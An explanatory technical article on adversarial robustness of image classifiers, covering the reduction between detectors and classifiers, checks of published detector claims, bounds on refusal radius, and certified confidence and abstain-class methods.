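Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0, a clean dog at 6, and ε = 4. The detector labels points between −1 and 1 "cat" and points between 5 and 7 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust on both clean inputs, because no point within 4 of the cat is labelled "dog" and no point within 4 of the dog is labelled "cat". An attacker now moves the cat to 1.8, which is within the halved budget of 2. The detector rejects this point, so the new classifier searches between −0.2 and 3.8. The only accepted points in that range are labelled "cat", so the classifier answers correctly. If the attacker could move the cat to 3, the search would have to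 run from 0 to 6 and would find points with both labels.

The general proof takes a clean image x on which the detector is robust, and any altered version x̂ within ε/2 of it.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, its answer is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector refuses x̂, the search cannot fail, because the detector accepts x itself, which is within ε/2 of x̂.
3. Any accepted input that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it is right too.

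The new classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector fails. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The third step holds for L∞, L2 and every other metric. It doesn't hold for stickers measured by the size of the patch they cover, because that measure violates the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two images to be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third image.

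Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors, including a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of change. Refusing to answer doesn't remove this trade-off, which matters for CCAT because its designers hoped that low confidence would extend to several norms at once.

### Checking published claims

The new classifier is useless in practice because, when the detector is a neural network, the search in the second step is a non-convex problem over thousands of pixel values. But the construction can still be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector's claimed robustness implies a classifier far better than any that exists, either the claim is wrong or the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

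Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether an impractically slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one. If it can, the implied breakthrough would be no surprise, but he gives reasons to doubt that it can. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, yet the same networks fail on many new ones. The slow classifier also uses its extra computing only when classifying an input, which probably helps less than unlimited computing during training would.

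He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where the designers had not reported robust error with detection, he calculated an upper bound by adding the share of clean images refused, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error on clean images. For one CIFAR-10 detector with an L2 budget of 4, the sum was 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, so the designers were claiming to handle at least 56% of images correctly. The best classifier he knew of classified only 10% correctly under attacks with a budget of 2.

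The table lists seven of the 14 detectors, including those by Miller and colleagues (2019), Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) and Jha and colleagues (2019). The last two columns show the percentage of images that withstand attack.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed for the detector at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
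| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30 | 55 |

Twelve of the 14 claims, all but the last two rows, implied a classifier better than the best available. The excess was two percentage points for *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* and 74 for one MNIST detector. The MNIST claim could not have been true, because its budget was larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Tramèr attributes most of the excess to tests that used only fixed attacks.

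A claim that passes the check may still be false. *The Odds are Odd* passed the check, although Tramèr and colleagues had already broken its defence with an adaptive attack.

It is less clear whether any of the 14 relied on confidence. Tramèr does not sort them by the score they use, and says only that many detectors apply a standard statistical test to a network's features. The most likely candidate is the one by Hendrycks and Gimpel. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by the same two researchers, based on the expectation that softmax outputs are more uniform on adversarial examples. But Hendrycks and Gimpel published two papers on detection at about the same time, so the method described may not be the one among the 14.

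The classifiers in the last column date from 2021 or earlier, so newer, better ones could have made some of the claims plausible. Chen and colleagues put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2023 at about 67% for a budget of 8/255. The Mahalanobis claim implies 81% at the larger budget of 10/255. Even if classifiers had improved by ten points since 2023, they would still fall short of that.

CCAT was not among the 14, but the same check applies to it. Its original CIFAR-10 error of 68.4% at a budget of 0.03 implies a classifier that withstands attack on at most 32% of images at 0.015. Ordinary robust classifiers reached about 79% at nearly the same distance, so the claim is modest. The error of 0.2% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 3 is more surprising. After allowing for refused clean images, it implies a classifier that withstands attack on about 98% of images at 1.5. The best classifier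 in Tramèr's comparison withstood attack on 72% at 2.1. This comparison doesn't refute the result, because the distances differ, but it is a reason to attack the network again.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. He showed how to turn a classifier with a standard robust error of β at distance ε/2 into a detector whose robust error with detection is at most β at distance ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if the classifier assigns any input within ε/2 of x̂ a different class from x̂.

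Suppose the classifier is robust around a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x̂ where the detector accepts a wrong class. The classifier must then assign that wrong class to every input within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier must assign it the right class because it is robust around x. This is a contradiction, so no such x̂ exists.

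However, the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

A certified classifier makes the detector practical because it comes with a fast way to prove that the class stays the same throughout a region. The detector rejects an input whenever the proof fails. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, note that such a detector flags every adversarial example but may also flag some clean images. Their MNIST classifier has a provable error below 5.8% at an L∞ budget of 0.1, so the converse construction gives a detector with the same error bound at 0.2.

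The converse also shows how much existing rejection rules could improve. With a perfect search, a classifier that keeps 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 would give a detector that keeps 79% at 8/255. Consistency-based rejection kept about 57% at 8/255. Its search radius was about a third of the 4/255 that the construction requires, but the underlying networks also differed, so the radius may not explain the whole gap.

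### How close to the boundary should a classifier refuse?

Chen and colleagues let the refusal radius vary. Starting from any classifier f* with two classes, they refuse every input within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Their theorem bounds the robust error curve R(α), which counts refusals as errors for changes of up to αε:

R(α) ≤ standard robust error of f* at distance ε′, where ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

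The first term covers refusals that count as errors. If a change of αε brings the image within δε of the boundary, the image was originally within (α + δ)ε of it. The second term covers accepted errors. As with consistency-based rejection, the refusal zone leaves at most (1 − δ)ε of the attacker's budget for reaching the boundary.

A larger δ makes it harder to cause accepted errors but easier to cause refusals. For a given α, ε′ is smallest when the two terms are equal, at δ = (1 − α)/2.

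| Refusals count as errors up to | Best refusal radius | Distance ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| 0.2ε | 0.40ε | 0.60ε |
| 0.5ε | 0.25ε | 0.75ε |
| ε | 0 | ε |

The first row gives Tramèr's factor of two, and in the last row rejection has no guaranteed benefit. Between them, the guaranteed benefit shrinks steadily as the penalty extends to larger changes. The bound is tight, since for any α there are simple problems where no classifier can do better.

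In Chen and colleagues' example, the classifier f* labels every clean image correctly, and every image is at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. If the boundary is at 0 on a line, ε is 4 and a clean point is at 3, an attacker can move the point to −1 and cause an error when there is no rejection. With δ = 1/4, the classifier refuses everything within 1 of the boundary, so the attacker can move the point only as far as the refusal zone. Forcing a refusal takes a move of about 2, which is half the attacker's budget. If all the clean points were between 3 and 4 from the boundary, rejection would lower the error from 100% to zero for a user who doesn't mind refusals after larger changes.

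The gain comes entirely from images at such intermediate distances. If every image were further than ε from the boundary, f* would already be robust. If most images were very close to the boundary, the classifier would have to refuse or misclassify many of them.

The theorem is about distance from the boundary, which confidence doesn't necessarily measure. A network can have a narrow peak of high confidence in a wrong class just past the boundary. A confidence threshold would accept an input at the top of that peak, but a perfect distance test would reject it.

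### Proving that no confident error exists

An attack gives only a lower bound on m(x), the highest probability that a wrong class can reach within the budget, while a certificate gives an upper bound. If an attack reaches 0.45 and the certified bound is 0.58, the true maximum lies between them. A classifier that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.6 will therefore not accept a wrong class for that image under any attack within the budget, whatever the attacker's skill or computing power.

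Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute such bounds with interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network.

1. Give each pixel value the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For each unit in the next layer, find the highest possible value by combining positive weights with the tops of the incoming ranges and negative weights with the bottoms. Reverse this for the lowest value.
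3. Apply the ReLU function to both ends of the range, which replaces negative values with zero.
4. Repeat these two steps up to the last hidden layer.
5. For each pair of classes k and l, compute an upper bound Dₖₗ on the difference zₖ − zₗ between their logits.
6. Convert these differences into a bound on each probability: pₖ ≤ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ).

As an example, a network takes a single pixel x with value 0.5 and has two hidden units, 2x − 0.5 and −3x + 2. An attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.1, so the pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the first unit from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The logit of "dog" minus that of "cat" is the sum of the two units minus 1.45. On the clean input, this difference is −0.45, and the network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.61. The interval bound on the difference uses each unit's maximum, giving 0.7 + 0.8 − 1.45 = 0.05, so the probability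 of "dog" is at most about 0.51.

The true maximum is only 0.41, because the first unit is highest when the second is lowest. The interval method ignores this connection and allows both units to be at their highest at once, so it can't prove that the answer stays "cat". It still proves that "dog" never reaches 0.6, which is all a confidence threshold requires. Certifying low confidence in the wrong classes can therefore be easier than certifying the right answer.

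In large networks, the slack in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer, so the network has to learn weights that keep the bounds tight. Bitterwolf and colleagues add a penalty on the bounds to the training loss and raise ε gradually to keep training stable. They apply the penalty to images that belong to none of the classes, such as a chimpanzee for a CIFAR-10 network. For one such image, they proved that no change of up to 0.01 per value could raise the confidence in any class above 22.7%.

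The table shows how well confidence separates the classifier's own test images from unfamiliar ones, measured as the area under the ROC curve in per cent. The guaranteed area assumes that confidence on every unfamiliar image reaches its upper bound.

| Classifier | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Unfamiliar images | Area under attack, ordinary | Area under attack, certified | Guaranteed area |
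|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.7 | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 34.2 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 95.5 | 96.3 | CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1 | 90.1 | CIFAR-100 | 13.0 | 48.2 | 42.3 |

Certified training barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell much further in networks trained with interval bounds to certify the right answer, to 85.2% on SVHN at a budget of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

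The guarantee is strong on SVHN but weak on CIFAR-10, where 42.3% is below chance. ACET, which trains against confidence-maximising attacks without computing bounds, did better there under attack (74.5%), but its guaranteed area was zero. The bounds may be too loose, so a guaranteed area of zero doesn't mean successful attacks exist. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their attacks may also have overestimated the robustness of some methods, since gradients often vanish on unfamiliar images. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a later method that also certifies bounds around unfamiliar images, with almost no loss of accuracy, and prevents confidence from approaching 1 far from the data.

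These guarantees do not cover altered photographs of the known classes, which CCAT is mainly designed to handle. The same formula would apply if computed only for the wrong classes. But a network would then have to keep those bounds low around every clean photograph while staying confident in the right class at the photograph itself, and it may lose much more accuracy as a result.

### Certified refusal on altered images

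Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, certify altered images of the known classes, using an abstain class instead of a confidence threshold. They need to prove that, at every point within the budget, either the true class or the abstain class scores at least as high as each wrong class.

The verifier can sometimes rule out "dog" even if neither "cat" nor "abstain" always beats it. Suppose a hidden value h can be anywhere from 0 to 1, "cat" leads "dog" by 1 − 2h, and "abstain" leads "dog" by 2h − 0.5. The first lead can fall to −1 and the second to −0.5, but their average is always 0.25. The larger lead can't be below the average, so "dog" never wins. In general, the verifier looks for a weighted average of the two leads that it can prove is never negative.

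Certification greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the provable robust error was 63.6% and the clean error was 55.6%. At 16/255, the robust error was 67.9% and the clean error was 66.4%. An adversarially trained network in the CCAT study misclassified 16.6% of clean images at a budget close to 8/255, but it had no proof of robustness.

These results fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr compares the 37% of images that this detector provably handles at 8/255 with the 39% that a certified classifier handles at 4/255. When both distances are doubled, the figures are 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. He considers this weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing power could clearly improve a certificate, for example by checking every point in the region.

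Baharlouei and colleagues extended the method to several abstain classes, reasoning that one class may not capture all kinds of adversarial example. Adding classes alone didn't help much, because the network used few of them. After adding a penalty for unused classes, they report gains in provable accuracy of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single abstain class.

The most recent certified results, from October 2026, are for Zhang and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin detectors. On CIFAR-10, the detectors achieved the full guarantee with SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, such designs reduce accuracy, and a conservative estimate of the constant can make the detector reject many clean images.

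On VGG16, a standard network without such a constant, the detectors provably refused only 62% to 82% of the successful attacks. A more cautious estimate of the constant raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also led the detectors to refuse more clean images and required more computing. These percentages cover only the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran, so they do not establish what share of images is safe from every attack.
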